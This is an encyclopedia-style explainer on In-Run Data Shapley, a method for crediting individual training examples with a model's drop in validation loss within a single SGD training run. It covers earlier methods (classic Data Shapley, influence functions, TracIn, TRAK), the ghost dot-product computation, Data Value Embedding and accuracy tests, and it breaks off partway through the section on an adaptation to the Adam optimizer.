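# In-Run Data Shapley: measuring what each training example contributed to one training run

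## The problem of crediting training data, and the earlier methods

In-Run Data Shapley is a method for scoring each example in a model's training data by how much it lowered the model's error on some chosen text. It calculates the scores during training, so the model doesn't have to be retrained. Jiachen T. Wang, Prateek Mittal, Dawn Song and Ruoxi Jia proposed it in a preprint in June 2024. The final version, *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2025), appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and received one of three honourable mentions for outstanding papers. The method is a form of training-data attribution, which assigns each training example a number for its effect on a model's behaviour or performance.

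A neural network has a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts an example. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Each step uses a small group of examples called a batch, and the learning rate sets how far the parameters move. This procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and one step of it looks like this:

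$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, $B_t$ for the batch and $\nabla \ell(w_t, z)$ for the gradient of the loss on example $z$. Developers track progress on validation text, which they hold out of training. (In the older work on image classifiers and medical models, held-out images or patient records play the same part.)

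When training lowers a model's loss on validation text, how much of the drop does each training example deserve credit for? Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, met this question while building a market for medical records with a large US hospital. Analysts would pay to train a model on patients' records, and somebody had to divide the money among the patients.

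The obvious way to measure an example's contribution is to delete it, retrain, and see how much worse the model gets. This difference is called the leave-one-out effect. It is misleading when examples overlap. If the training set holds two copies of a useful page, deleting either copy changes almost nothing, so both score near zero even though the model learned a good deal from the page.

### The Shapley value

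Game theory has an older version of this problem, in which several players earn a sum together and have to split it. If the players joined the group one at a time, each would raise the total by some amount on joining. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution gives each player the average of that amount over every possible joining order.

To apply this to data, one needs a utility function $U$, a rule that gives each set of training examples a number for how useful it is. For a training set $D$ of $N$ examples, the Shapley value of example $z$ is

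$$\phi_z(U) = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ U(E_\pi \cup \{z\}) - U(E_\pi) \right]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all $N!$ orders in which the examples could join, and $E_\pi$ is the set of examples that join before $z$ in that order. The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of $z$, the amount $z$ adds to the examples already there. Because $z$ comes first, second or last equally often, small and large sets carry the same weight in the average.

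Two examples, A and B, might have $U(\text{A}) = 4$, $U(\text{B}) = 2$, $U(\text{A and B}) = 5$ and $U(\text{nothing}) = 0$. If A arrives first, A adds 4 and B adds 1. If B arrives first, B adds 2 and A adds 3. A's average is 3.5 and B's is 1.5, which sum to 5. Leave-one-out would give A 3 and B 1, which sum to 4. The missing unit is the part that either example could have supplied. Leave-one-out credits it to neither, while the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

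Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Null player: an example that never changes the utility of any set gets zero.
- Symmetry: two examples that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them get the same value.
- Linearity: if one utility function is a weighted sum of two others, an example's value under it is the same weighted sum of its values under those two.
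- Efficiency: the values of all the examples add up to $U(D)$, given that the empty set has utility zero.

Linearity is convenient in practice because it means an example's value for a collection of validation texts is the sum of its values for each text.

Efficiency, the requirement that the shares add up to the total, is the most disputed of the four axioms. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) relay an argument that machine learning can do without it, since utility there is seldom money and tasks such as finding bad data need only a ranking. But the case for the Shapley value as the one fair rule depends on efficiency. All semivalues, a family of rules that includes leave-one-out, satisfy the other three axioms. Efficiency probably matters to someone dividing royalties, but someone removing bad data has little reason to care about it.

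### Classic Data Shapley

Jia and colleagues (2019) and Ghorbani and Zou, in *What is your data worth?* (2019), applied the Shapley value to training data. Both teams treated training examples as the players and defined the utility of a set $S$ through retraining, as $U(S) = \text{Perf}(\mathcal{A}(S))$, where $\mathcal{A}(S)$ is the model that the learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ produces from $S$, and $\text{Perf}$ is that model's performance on held-out data.

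The resulting values depend on the task as well as on the data. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient data from 22 British health centres for predicting several cancers, and the Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value for colon cancer. They suspected that the centre's population was unusual, because age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer overall, but the diagnosed and healthy patients in the Nottingham data did not differ significantly in age.

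Calculating Shapley values exactly requires training a model on every possible subset of the $N$ training examples. There are $2^N$ subsets, which is already more than a million for 20 examples. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimated the values by sampling. Their algorithm draws a random order, adds examples one by one, retrains after each addition and credits each example with the resulting change in performance. Once performance is close to that of the full dataset, it assigns zero credit to the remaining examples and draws a new order. Jia and colleagues calculated that basic sampling needs on the order of $N^2 \log N$ trainings, and found a scheme that needs about $N(\log N)^2$. For a thousand examples, ignoring constants, these come to about seven million and fifty thousand trainings, respectively. Neither method is practical for a large language model, which its developers can hardly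 afford to train twice.

Randomness in training also makes the values noisy. SGD starts from random parameters and shuffles the data, so the same subset can yield models of different quality from one run to the next. Wang and Jia estimated the values of images from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, five times, changing only the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.038, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. For leave-one-out, it was about 0.001. One could define utility as the average performance over many trainings on each subset, but that would multiply the amount of computation, which was already too large.

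The limitation that matters most for what follows is that classic Data Shapley, even if computed exactly, credits a training procedure rather than a specific model. It averages what an example adds across many models, most of which nobody will ever use, and gives the example a single score for all the models the procedure might produce. But a company ships one model, which was trained from specific random starting parameters on documents in a specific order. An example may have contributed a lot in that run and little in most others.

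The right kind of credit depends on the purpose. Wang and colleagues accept that a judgement of data quality should not depend on one random seed, so crediting the training procedure suits that purpose. Explaining or debugging a deployed model calls for credit specific to that model. Crediting a single run is formally difficult because the order of the examples affects the result, whereas Shapley's framework requires a utility that depends only on which examples are in the set. In-Run Data Shapley avoids this problem by treating each training step as a small game of its own.

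The last difficulty is choosing hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size. Good settings depend on the amount of data, so a model trained on a tenth of the data could keep the settings tuned for all of it or get its own. The definition does not specify which, and the choice can change the values considerably. Still, retraining works with any learning algorithm, including those that do not learn in steps, and it needs no changes to the training code.

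### Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK

Other researchers looked for ways to avoid most of the retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a tool from statistics that estimates the leave-one-out effect from the finished model alone. Give example $z$ slightly more weight in the training loss and work out how the best parameters would shift. Then work out what that shift does to the validation loss. Removing $z$ from a set of $n$ examples amounts to changing its weight by $-1/n$, which gives

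$$\ell(\hat{w}_{-z}, z_{\text{val}}) - \ell(\hat{w}, z_{\text{val}}) \approx \frac{1}{n} \nabla \ell(\hat{w}, z_{\text{val}})^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\hat{w}, z)$$

The left side is the rise in validation loss when the model with parameters $\hat{w}$ is replaced by one retrained without $z$, so a positive value means that $z$ was helpful. $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang interpret it as the other training examples' resistance to changes in the parameters. In directions where those examples barely constrain the parameters, a single example can move the model further.

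The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For the small version of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, it has about 15 million billion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building the full table by computing only its products with vectors. Their derivation also assumes that the model is exactly at the minimum of a strictly convex loss, one shaped like a single smooth bowl, and neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. To compensate, Koh and Liang add a constant to the curvature, a step called damping, and their estimates still tracked real retraining well on one small unconverged network. Damping does not solve the problem with duplicates, because leave-one-out has that problem even when it is estimated accurately.

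TracIn measures influence without considering the removal of examples. It holds the training set fixed and follows the parameters over time, whereas earlier methods define influence through changes to the training set, as the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) began with a run that uses one example per step. In such a run, the credit for an example $z$ is the sum of the drops in validation loss at the steps that used $z$. Over all examples, these credits sum exactly to the total fall in loss.

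Real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide one drop in loss among the members of a batch. Garima and colleagues got past this with an approximation. Steps are small, so the drop in loss at each step is roughly the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients, one from the validation text and one from the batch. The batch gradient is an average over its members, which splits the credit automatically:

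$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{val}}) = \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b} \; g_t(z) \cdot g_t(z_{\text{val}})$$

Here $b$ is the batch size, and $g_t(z)$ is short for the gradient of the loss on $z$ at step $t$. When the two gradients point broadly the same way, the dot product is positive and the step on $z$ helped. Two copies of a page each collect credit whenever they turn up, and the formula needs neither a Hessian nor a converged model. Wang and colleagues call this full sum TracIn-Ideal, and it equals the simplest form of the In-Run score. (Confusingly, Garima and colleagues had used that name for the exact drop in loss with one example per step.)

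Garima and colleagues considered the full sum impractical because computing it requires replaying the whole run. Their working version, TracInCP, computes the dot products only at checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training. It assumes that training visits each example once between consecutive checkpoints. This takes much less computation, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that relying on selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

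Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, set a different goal: to predict what a model would output if someone trained it on a given subset of the data. Their method first replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters. Training then looks like logistic regression, a simple and well-understood statistical model, with each example's gradient as its input. (This is the gradient of the model's output, where the methods above use the gradient of the loss.) These gradients are enormous, so TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix that shortens them while roughly preserving their dot products. Write $\tilde{g}_i$ for the shortened gradient of training example $i$, $G$ for the table of all of them, and $p_i$ for the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on example $i$. The score from one model is

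$$\tau_i = \tilde{g}_{\text{val}}^{\top} \, (G^\top G)^{-1} \, \tilde{g}_i \, (1 - p_i)$$

The factor $1 - p_i$ shrinks the score of an example that the model already predicts correctly with confidence. The rest of the formula resembles an influence function with $G^\top G$ in place of the Hessian, and Park and colleagues note that a standard approximation to the Hessian leads to the same formula. TRAK trains several models on random subsets of the training data, averages $1 - p_i$ and the rest separately across them, and multiplies the two averages. Finally, it sets the smallest scores to zero, on the grounds that a prediction usually depends on few training examples.

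Two training runs on identical data can produce noticeably different models. Park and colleagues average out this difference because, they argue, the data cannot by definition explain variation that comes from the random seed. Wang and colleagues keep the randomness and define credit using the actual batches and their order. The two positions are compatible, because each example still changed the parameters in a definite way within a given run, even though the data cannot explain why one run differs from another.

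In-Run Data Shapley combines Shapley's rule for sharing credit with TracIn's approach of following a single run. It requires choosing the validation text before training begins. The method is also specific to SGD, as *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) stresses, but many developers use Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter.

| Method | Question it answers | Models or checkpoints needed | Main assumption |
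|---|---|---|---|
| Classic Data Shapley | How much does an example add, on average over subsets, under this training procedure? | A newly trained model for every subset sampled | Repeated training gives stable results, with suitable settings for every subset |
| Influence functions | What would removing the example and retraining do to the loss? | One finished model | The model sits at the minimum of a convex loss |
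| TracIn | How much did the steps that used the example lower the loss in this run? | Several saved checkpoints, or every step for TracIn-Ideal | Steps are small, and the checkpoints represent the steps between them |
| TRAK | How would the output change with a different training subset? | Several models trained on random subsets | The model is close to linear around its final parameters |
| In-Run Data Shapley | What was the example's Shapley share of the change in loss, added up over the steps of this run? | One training run, scored as it proceeds | Steps are small, and training uses SGD |

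## How the score is defined and computed during training

In-Run Data Shapley treats each training step as a separate game whose players are the examples in that step's batch. It divides the step's change in validation loss among them. If the step had used only a subset $S$ of the batch $B_t$, starting from the same parameters $w_t$, it would have ended at $w_t - \eta_t G_S$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $G_S$ is the sum of the gradients of the examples in $S$.

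The utility of $S$ is the drop in validation loss that this smaller step would have caused:

$$U^{(t)}(S) = \ell(w_t, z_{\text{val}}) - \ell(w_t - \eta_t G_S, \, z_{\text{val}})$$

Wang and colleagues define the utility of a step as the validation loss after it minus the loss before it. Their formulas therefore give helpful examples negative values, but in their experiments they treat negative values as evidence of harm. The formulas below flip the sign, so a positive score always means that the example lowered the validation loss.

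Defining the game this way avoids the problem of order. A step adds up the gradients in its batch, so the utility depends only on which examples are in $S$, not on their order. The order of the batches and the random starting parameters still matter, but their effects are already contained in $w_t$.

Examples outside the batch get zero credit for that step, because they change nothing. Every training example thus has a value at every step, and by the linearity axiom these values add up to the In-Run score:

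$$\phi_z = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \phi_z\left(U^{(t)}\right)$$

By the efficiency axiom, the credits at each step sum to that step's drop in validation loss. An example's score is the sum of its credits over all $T$ steps, so the scores of all examples sum to the total drop in validation loss over the run.

### The first-order and second-order scores

Calculating these values exactly would mean measuring the validation loss for every subset of every batch. A batch of 16 examples has 65,536 subsets. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. One training step moves the parameters only slightly, so the approximation should be good. As before, $g_t(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on example $z$ at step $t$. Write $H_{\text{val}}$ for the Hessian of the validation loss at $w_t$. Then

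$$U^{(t)}(S) \approx \eta_t \, g_t(z_{\text{val}}) \cdot G_S - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2} \, G_S^\top H_{\text{val}} \, G_S$$

The first-order score keeps only the first term. In that case an example adds the same amount to every subset, so averaging over joining orders is trivial:

$$\phi_z^{(1)} = \eta_t \, g_t(z_{\text{val}}) \cdot g_t(z)$$

Summing this over the steps that used $z$ gives exactly TracIn-Ideal. The learning rate here already includes the division by batch size. The Shapley axioms give TracIn-Ideal a new justification but don't change its value. When contributions add up, leaving one example out of the step also gives the same number. Wang and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate the full sum, which is the practical advance at first order. They also point out that the TracInCP implementation saved memory by using only the network's last layer, which can distort the scores.

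The Shapley value makes a difference once the curvature term is included, because examples then interact. If two gradients push the parameters in the same direction, the second push may be worth less than the first. In a random joining order, any other example arrives before $z$ half the time, so $z$ bears half of each interaction. The second-order score is

$$\phi_z^{(2)} = \eta_t \, g_t(z_{\text{val}}) \cdot g_t(z) - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2} \, g_t(z)^\top H_{\text{val}} \sum_{z_j \in B_t} g_t(z_j)$$

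A model with two parameters illustrates this. The learning rate is 0.1, the validation gradient is $(2, 1)$ and the Hessian is $2I$, so the loss curves equally in both directions. The batch contains examples A, B and C, and B is a copy of A.

| Example | Gradient | First-order credit | Second-order credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −0.10 | −0.10 |
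| Whole batch | (1, 1) | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The dot product of A's gradient with the validation gradient is 2, and multiplying by the learning rate gives 0.20. The correction uses the batch total $(1, 1)$ multiplied by the Hessian, which is $(2, 2)$. Its dot product with A's gradient is 2, and multiplying by $0.1^2/2$ gives 0.01. Subtracting this leaves A with 0.19. C's correction is zero. If the loss is exactly quadratic, the step lowers it by 0.28, which equals the sum of the second-order credits. The first-order credits add up to 0.02 more than that.

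Averaging over the joining orders gives A the same score, 0.19. A adds 0.19 if it joins first, 0.17 if it joins second after B, 0.21 if it joins second after C, and 0.19 if it joins last. Without B in the batch, A would score 0.20, so having a copy in the batch lowers A's score by 0.01.

The sum in the formula covers only the current batch, although Wang and colleagues interpret the correction as spreading value among similar examples in the training set. Copies of a page in different batches therefore don't reduce each other's credit through this term, and in a large corpus split into batches of 16, most copies will be in different batches. A later copy will probably still receive less credit than the first, because its gradient shrinks once the model has learned the page, while the first copy's credit stays the same.

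### Getting the scores from the backward pass

The formulas need each example's gradient, but ordinary training produces only the sum of the gradients in a batch. Training software calculates gradients in a backward pass, which works back from the loss through the network layer by layer. A graphics processor (GPU) runs this pass on the whole batch at once. The direct way to get individual gradients is to run a separate backward pass for each example. With the batches of 16 that Wang and colleagues used for pretraining, that would make training at least 16 times slower.

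Their solution, the ghost dot-product, relies on the structure of these gradients. Most of a language model's parameters sit in linear layers, which multiply an input vector $a$ by a table of weights. During the backward pass, the software also calculates a vector $b$, which describes how the loss would respond to changes in the layer's output. One example's gradient for the whole table is the outer product of $a$ and $b$, meaning that each entry is one number from $a$ times one number from $b$. The dot product of two such gradients therefore splits into two small dot products:

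$$(a_1 \otimes b_1) \cdot (a_2 \otimes b_2) = (a_1 \cdot a_2)(b_1 \cdot b_2)$$

Suppose one example has $a = (1, 2)$ and $b = (3, 1)$, and another has $a = (2, 0)$ and $b = (1, 1)$. The inputs have a dot product of 2 and the output vectors a dot product of 4, so the dot product of the two gradients for this layer is $2 \times 4 = 8$. Building the gradients first would give tables with rows $(3, 1), (6, 2)$ and $(2, 2), (0, 0)$. Multiplying matching entries and adding them also gives $6 + 2 = 8$. The shortcut saves little work here, but for a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, it avoids building tables of about 2.4 million numbers each. Adding the results for all layers gives the dot product of the full gradients.

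For text, a layer has an input and an output vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the calculation has to compare every position in one text with every position in the other. For texts of $n$ tokens and a layer with $d_1$ inputs and $d_2$ outputs, Wang and colleagues find that the shortcut saves memory only if $2n^2 < d_1 d_2$. At their maximum length of 1,024 tokens, $2n^2$ is about 2.1 million, which exceeds the $d_1 d_2$ of about 590,000 for a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs. Building the gradient tables uses less memory in such a layer, and either method needs only one backward pass.

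Wang and colleagues add the validation text to the batch so that the same pass also produces the validation gradient. The model must not learn from that text, so they compute the parameter update from the stored vectors of the training examples alone. Both techniques come from research on differential privacy, where developers limit how much any single example can affect a model, so they need the size of each example's gradient.

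The second-order score needs one more backward pass. The correction for every example in the batch contains the same vector, the Hessian times the sum of the batch's gradients. The method computes this vector without building the Hessian. It takes the dot product of the validation gradient with the batch sum, holds the batch sum constant, and uses the second pass to differentiate the result again with respect to the parameters. Wang and colleagues then compute the dot product between this vector and each example's gradient, again breaking it into small pieces, layer by layer. The algebra is longer here because a change in one layer also alters the validation text's output vectors in other layers. In the example above, the shared vector is $(2, 2)$, and the method would calculate it once for A, B and C together.

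Wang and colleagues measured the cost by training GPT-2 Small on a single GPU:

| Training run | Examples per second | Share of normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 | 100% |
| First-order score, ghost method | 70.5 | 93% |
| Second-order score, ghost method | 34.4 | 45% |
| First-order score, direct method | 4.2 | 6% |
| Second-order score, direct method | 1.8 | 2% |

The In-Run Data Shapley paper describes the ghost methods as more than 30 times faster than the direct ones, but its figures imply speedups of about 17 times for the first-order score and 19 times for the second-order score. The speedup also depends on how efficiently the direct version is written. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* reports that, for its own variant of the method on the same model, the direct version was only 3.6 times slower than ordinary training, though it needed two and a half times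 as much memory. The comparison with ordinary training is more useful to a developer, and it shows that computing first-order scores with the ghost method reduces training speed by about 7%. This assumes that the batch and the validation text fit into the GPU's memory together. If they don't, the developer has to split the batch and run more backward passes.

### Other runs and later questions

The method doesn't randomly sample subsets, so the scores for a given run are fixed. A run with another random seed would visit different parameters and could give the same example a different score. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) showed in *f-INE* that a small change to training can shift scores of this kind. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of one class. One of these images got a high influence score when it came early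 and a much lower one when it came later. The examples ranked as most important by TracIn, TRAK and influence functions also differed considerably between random seeds. Panda and colleagues did not test the In-Run score, but it shares TracIn's basic formula.

This doesn't matter when describing one run, but it is a problem for someone who wants to delete harmful data and retrain, because the next run may differ. Panda and colleagues describe two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by one point, but only in a tenth of runs. The average gain is the same, and a score from one run can't distinguish the two cases. A developer who will retrain once should probably remove the first, while one who will train many models and keep the best has more to gain from removing the second.

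The developer has to choose the validation text before training starts, because each step's credit uses the validation gradient at that step's parameters, which training then overwrites. Wang and colleagues note that the text is often available in advance, for example when it comes from a public benchmark or a regulator's requirements. But the answers that a finished model will give to users aren't available before training. For such cases they suggest saving checkpoints and calculating approximate scores from them, as TracInCP does, though they concede that it is unclear which checkpoints to save.

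### Effects on later steps

The largest gap in the theory is that the score captures only an example's immediate effect and misses its influence on later steps. The In-Run calculation starts every step from the parameters that the full run reached, but a run that used only a subset of the data would have drifted away from those parameters after the first step. Wang and colleagues are therefore not quite right to interpret the summed utility of a subset as the total change in loss if training had used only that subset. If an early page makes later mathematics papers easier to learn from, the papers get all the credit for the drops in loss at their own steps. And if later training undoes the effect of an example, the example still keeps its credit.

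Following the effect forward requires a different definition. Remove an example $z$ from the one step $s$ that used it, continue with the same batches in the same order, and compare the final models. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, call the difference in validation loss the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect. (Four of the five authors also wrote the In-Run paper. The fifth is James Zou, who co-wrote one of the two papers that introduced classic Data Shapley.)

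Their method, Data Value Embedding, estimates this effect without repeating the run. Removing $z$ leaves the parameters displaced by $\eta_s g_s(z)$. At the next step, the displaced model has slightly different gradients, and the difference is roughly the Hessian of the batch's training loss, $H_k$, times the displacement. The step therefore multiplies the displacement by $I - \eta_k H_k$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and every later step does the same with its own Hessian. At the end of training, the rise in validation loss from removing $z$ is approximately

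$$\nabla \ell(w_T, z_{\text{val}})^\top \; \eta_s \left[ \prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k) \right] g_s(z)$$

A positive value again means that the example helped. For an example used in the very last step, the product disappears and the result is almost the same as the first-order In-Run credit. For examples used earlier, the two can differ greatly. If the training loss in the two-parameter model also had curvature $2I$ at every later step, each step would multiply A's displacement by 0.8. After ten steps, about 11% of it would remain, but A's In-Run credit would still be 0.19. In a direction where the loss is flat, the displacement would not shrink.

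Only the validation gradient in the formula depends on the validation text. Wang and colleagues combine everything else into one vector per training example, called the data value embedding. They can then score each example against any text by taking a single dot product of its embedding with the text's gradient, so the validation text can be chosen after training.

Calculating the embeddings starts at the last training step and works backwards, using compressed gradients stored during training. Each Hessian is replaced with an approximation built from the gradients of the examples in the batch. An example's embedding then equals its own gradient, scaled by the learning rate, minus a weighted sum of the embeddings of later examples. The weights are largest for later examples whose gradients resemble its own. An early page about quantum computing therefore loses influence if many similar pages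 follow, and keeps it if few do. In-Run Data Shapley does nearly the opposite when copies appear in different batches, since it tends to give the first copy the highest score.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter language model, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large public text collection. Examples from a short period at the start of training strongly influenced the final model. Influence then fell to a low level and rose gradually towards the end. They suggest that early steps move the parameters so far that later training never fully cancels them, while the many steps after the middle of the run wash out the effect of examples seen there. The embeddings for this 1% of the Pile took up 171 gigabytes on disk.

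Looking further ahead increases the error, because each later step adds another approximation. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked the method's estimates by removing examples and retraining. For GPT-2, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects was between 0.37 and 0.48, depending on the learning rate. Part of the error came from using a formula for SGD on models trained with a version of Adam, and correcting the formula raised the correlation to between 0.73 and 0.84. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run. On a small digit classifier, the corrected formula's correlation was 0.79 at the lowest learning rate tested and 0.21 at the highest. When Deng and colleagues used such scores to choose training data, looking a few steps ahead often worked at least as well as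 following effects to the end of training. So the In-Run score's short horizon isn't purely a weakness, but it does mean that a developer can't use the score to predict how removing an example would change the final model.

Data Value Embedding still assumes that the later batches stay the same. This holds for pretraining on a fixed collection of text, but not when a model helps to produce its own training data, as in reinforcement learning. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes the effect of a change when the recorded data is replayed from its effect when the changed model collects new data. He proves that replay cannot in general reveal the second effect, and constructs a case in which the two effects have opposite signs.

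## Controlled tests of accuracy, against other methods and against retraining

### The formulas against their own definition

The simplest test of accuracy compares the formulas' scores with the Shapley values they approximate. Wang and colleagues did this for one step of GPT-2's training on the Pile, step 3,500, with a batch of 16 and a learning rate of 0.0003. They drew 1,000 random joining orders for the 16 examples and measured how the validation loss changed as each example joined. This takes up to 16,000 loss measurements, about a quarter of the number needed for exact values. The root mean square error between the formulas' scores and the sampled values was only about 0.0003, even at first order.

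An error of that size is hard to judge without knowing how large the scores are. Rank correlations are easier to interpret, and Wang and colleagues report them for two higher learning rates, where the Taylor approximation should be less accurate. The correlation was 0.99 at a learning rate of 0.0006, the highest in their own pretraining runs, and 0.79 at 0.005, which is well above normal rates for pretraining.

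In a separate check, Wang and colleagues compared the predicted change in loss with the true change for subsets of a batch. The first-order prediction had a rank correlation above 0.94, and adding the second-order term, which accounts for curvature, brought no notable improvement. Calculating the second-order score halves the training speed, so most developers have little reason to do it. The result also means that examples in the same batch barely interact at normal learning rates, so choosing Shapley's rule over leave-one-out within a step makes little practical difference.

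This test covers one step of one small model. It does not check the definition, including the assumption that every step starts from the parameters of the full run. It also does not show whether the scores are useful.

### Finding mislabelled images and choosing training data

Wang and colleagues compared the In-Run score with other methods on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of which had wrong labels. The model was ResNet18, an image classifier pretrained on a larger image collection. They kept the test small because some of the other methods require training the model many times, and they allowed each of those methods 1,000 training runs.

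Mislabelled images should get low scores. The AUROC measures how often a method gives a randomly chosen mislabelled image a lower score than a correctly labelled one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Wang and colleagues also retrained the model on only the highest-scoring images and measured its accuracy. The table shows some of their results, averaged over three runs.

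| Method | AUROC for mislabelled images | Accuracy keeping 20% | Keeping 60% | Keeping 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN-Shapley | 0.760 | 35.4% | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| In-Run, second-order | 0.680 | 34.2% | 54.4% | 58.0% |
| In-Run, first-order | 0.678 | 34.4% | 54.1% | 58.0% |
| Influence functions | 0.654 | 32.0% | 53.0% | 58.0% |
| TRAK, 25 checkpoints | 0.617 | 33.2% | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Classic Data Shapley | 0.582 | 31.7% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
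| TRAK, one checkpoint | 0.511 | 32.9% | 51.7% | 57.2% |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 35.0% | 52.5% | 55.9% |

KNN-Shapley was clearly the best at finding wrong labels. It calculates Shapley values for a much simpler model, which labels an image from the five most similar training images, so an image whose label disagrees with its neighbours' labels stands out. The In-Run score came second, but its lead over influence functions was only about 0.025, while both methods' results varied by about 0.05 between runs. The test therefore doesn't show that either of these two methods is better.

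Classic Data Shapley and TRAK may have scored low partly because of how they were run. Classic Data Shapley used a thousand trainings, far fewer than the sampling schemes of Jia and colleagues need for this many examples, so its values were probably very noisy. TRAK used checkpoints from a single run, although Park and colleagues designed it to average over several separately trained models.

Wang and colleagues left TRAK out of their language-model tests. They say that it generally needs several trained models to perform well, that its original code doesn't work with models from Hugging Face, a widely used software library, and that the largest experiment in the TRAK paper was fine-tuning BERT-base, a small language model. These are understandable reasons to skip a comparison that would take a lot of computation, but without it, the evidence for preferring the In-Run score to TRAK comes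 from 1,000 small images.

The results for choosing training data are less encouraging. When Wang and colleagues kept only 20% of the images, every method except KNN-Shapley did worse than random choice. The In-Run score was worse by less than a percentage point, which is within the variation between runs. When they kept 60% or 80%, it beat random choice by about two percentage points, probably in large part because it removed some of the mislabelled images.

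*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why picking the top scorers can fail. The Shapley values of $n$ examples compress the utilities of all $2^n$ subsets into $n$ numbers, so two utility functions can have identical Shapley values but different best subsets. For example, pictures of cats might all have high values because the model needs some of them, and selecting the top 20% of examples would then include far too many. To avoid this, Tian and colleagues score each training example separately for each validation example. They then choose a set that covers many validation examples, giving less and less credit for those that the set already covers. They analysed classic Data Shapley and its relatives, but the problem affects any method that ranks examples by a single number each.

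### Agreement with classic Data Shapley

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, tested how closely In-Run scores match the classic values on Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations. They trained a graph neural network to sort the papers into seven topics using each paper's words and its links to other papers. To estimate the classic values, they retrained the model about 28 million times on different subsets, which took 56 hours.

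The In-Run scores took between two and five minutes to compute, and their correlation with the classic values was about 0.35. Yang and colleagues' own method took two hours and reached a correlation of 0.52. It still retrains the network, but only on papers within two links of the one being classified, and it reuses each trained network wherever it can. The rank correlations were closer, at 0.38 for their method and 0.32 for In-Run.

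The correlation of 0.35 is probably low mostly because the In-Run score and the classic value measure different things, and because the classic values are noisy. The classic value also reflects what a paper adds to very small subsets, so the In-Run score is not an estimate of it. The Taylor approximation seems to explain little of the disagreement, since including the curvature raised the correlation only from 0.344 to 0.347. Yang and colleagues found that the classic values were the worst guide to choosing training papers for this network, which they attribute to random differences between retrainings.

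That doesn't help someone who wants to use the In-Run score to pick a small training set. A network trained on the top 5% of papers by In-Run score was 38% accurate, compared with 79% for the top 5% by Yang and colleagues' method and 89% for the full training set. Using the top 10% raised the In-Run accuracy by only about two percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the top papers scored highly because they pointed in the same direction as the full run, which doesn't make them a good training set on their own. Yang and colleagues' method also ranks papers by a single number, so that can't be the whole problem.

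### Training with Adam

The formulas assume plain SGD, but Wang and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, a version of Adam, and scored the examples as if they had used SGD. They call this a proxy that worked well in practice. The ResNet18 test also used Adam.

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradients and one of its squared gradients. It moves each parameter by the first average divided by the square root of the second. This boosts the updates to parameters whose gradients are usually small, which can change which examples matter. Suppose one example's gradient is $(1, 0)$, another's is $(0, 0.1)$, and the validation gradient is $(1, 1)$. The SGD formula gives the first example ten times as much credit. But if gradients are typically about 1 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second, Adam divides by those sizes, and the two examples should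 get equal credit. Because of momentum, each step also depends on the gradients of earlier batches. For both reasons, the SGD-based scores from an AdamW run don't add up to the fall in validation loss.

In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues adapt the score to Adam. They hold the two running averages fixed at each step and calculate the update that one example would produce on top of them. The exact formula is too complicated for the ghost dot-product, because the example's gradient also appears in the denominator. They simplify it with another Taylor expansion and drop the smaller terms, which leaves, with the sign flipped as before,

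$$\phi_z \approx \eta_t \; g_t(z_{\text{val}}) \cdot \frac{c_1 m_{t-1} + c_2 \, g_t(z)}{\sqrt{v_{t-1}} + \epsilon}$$

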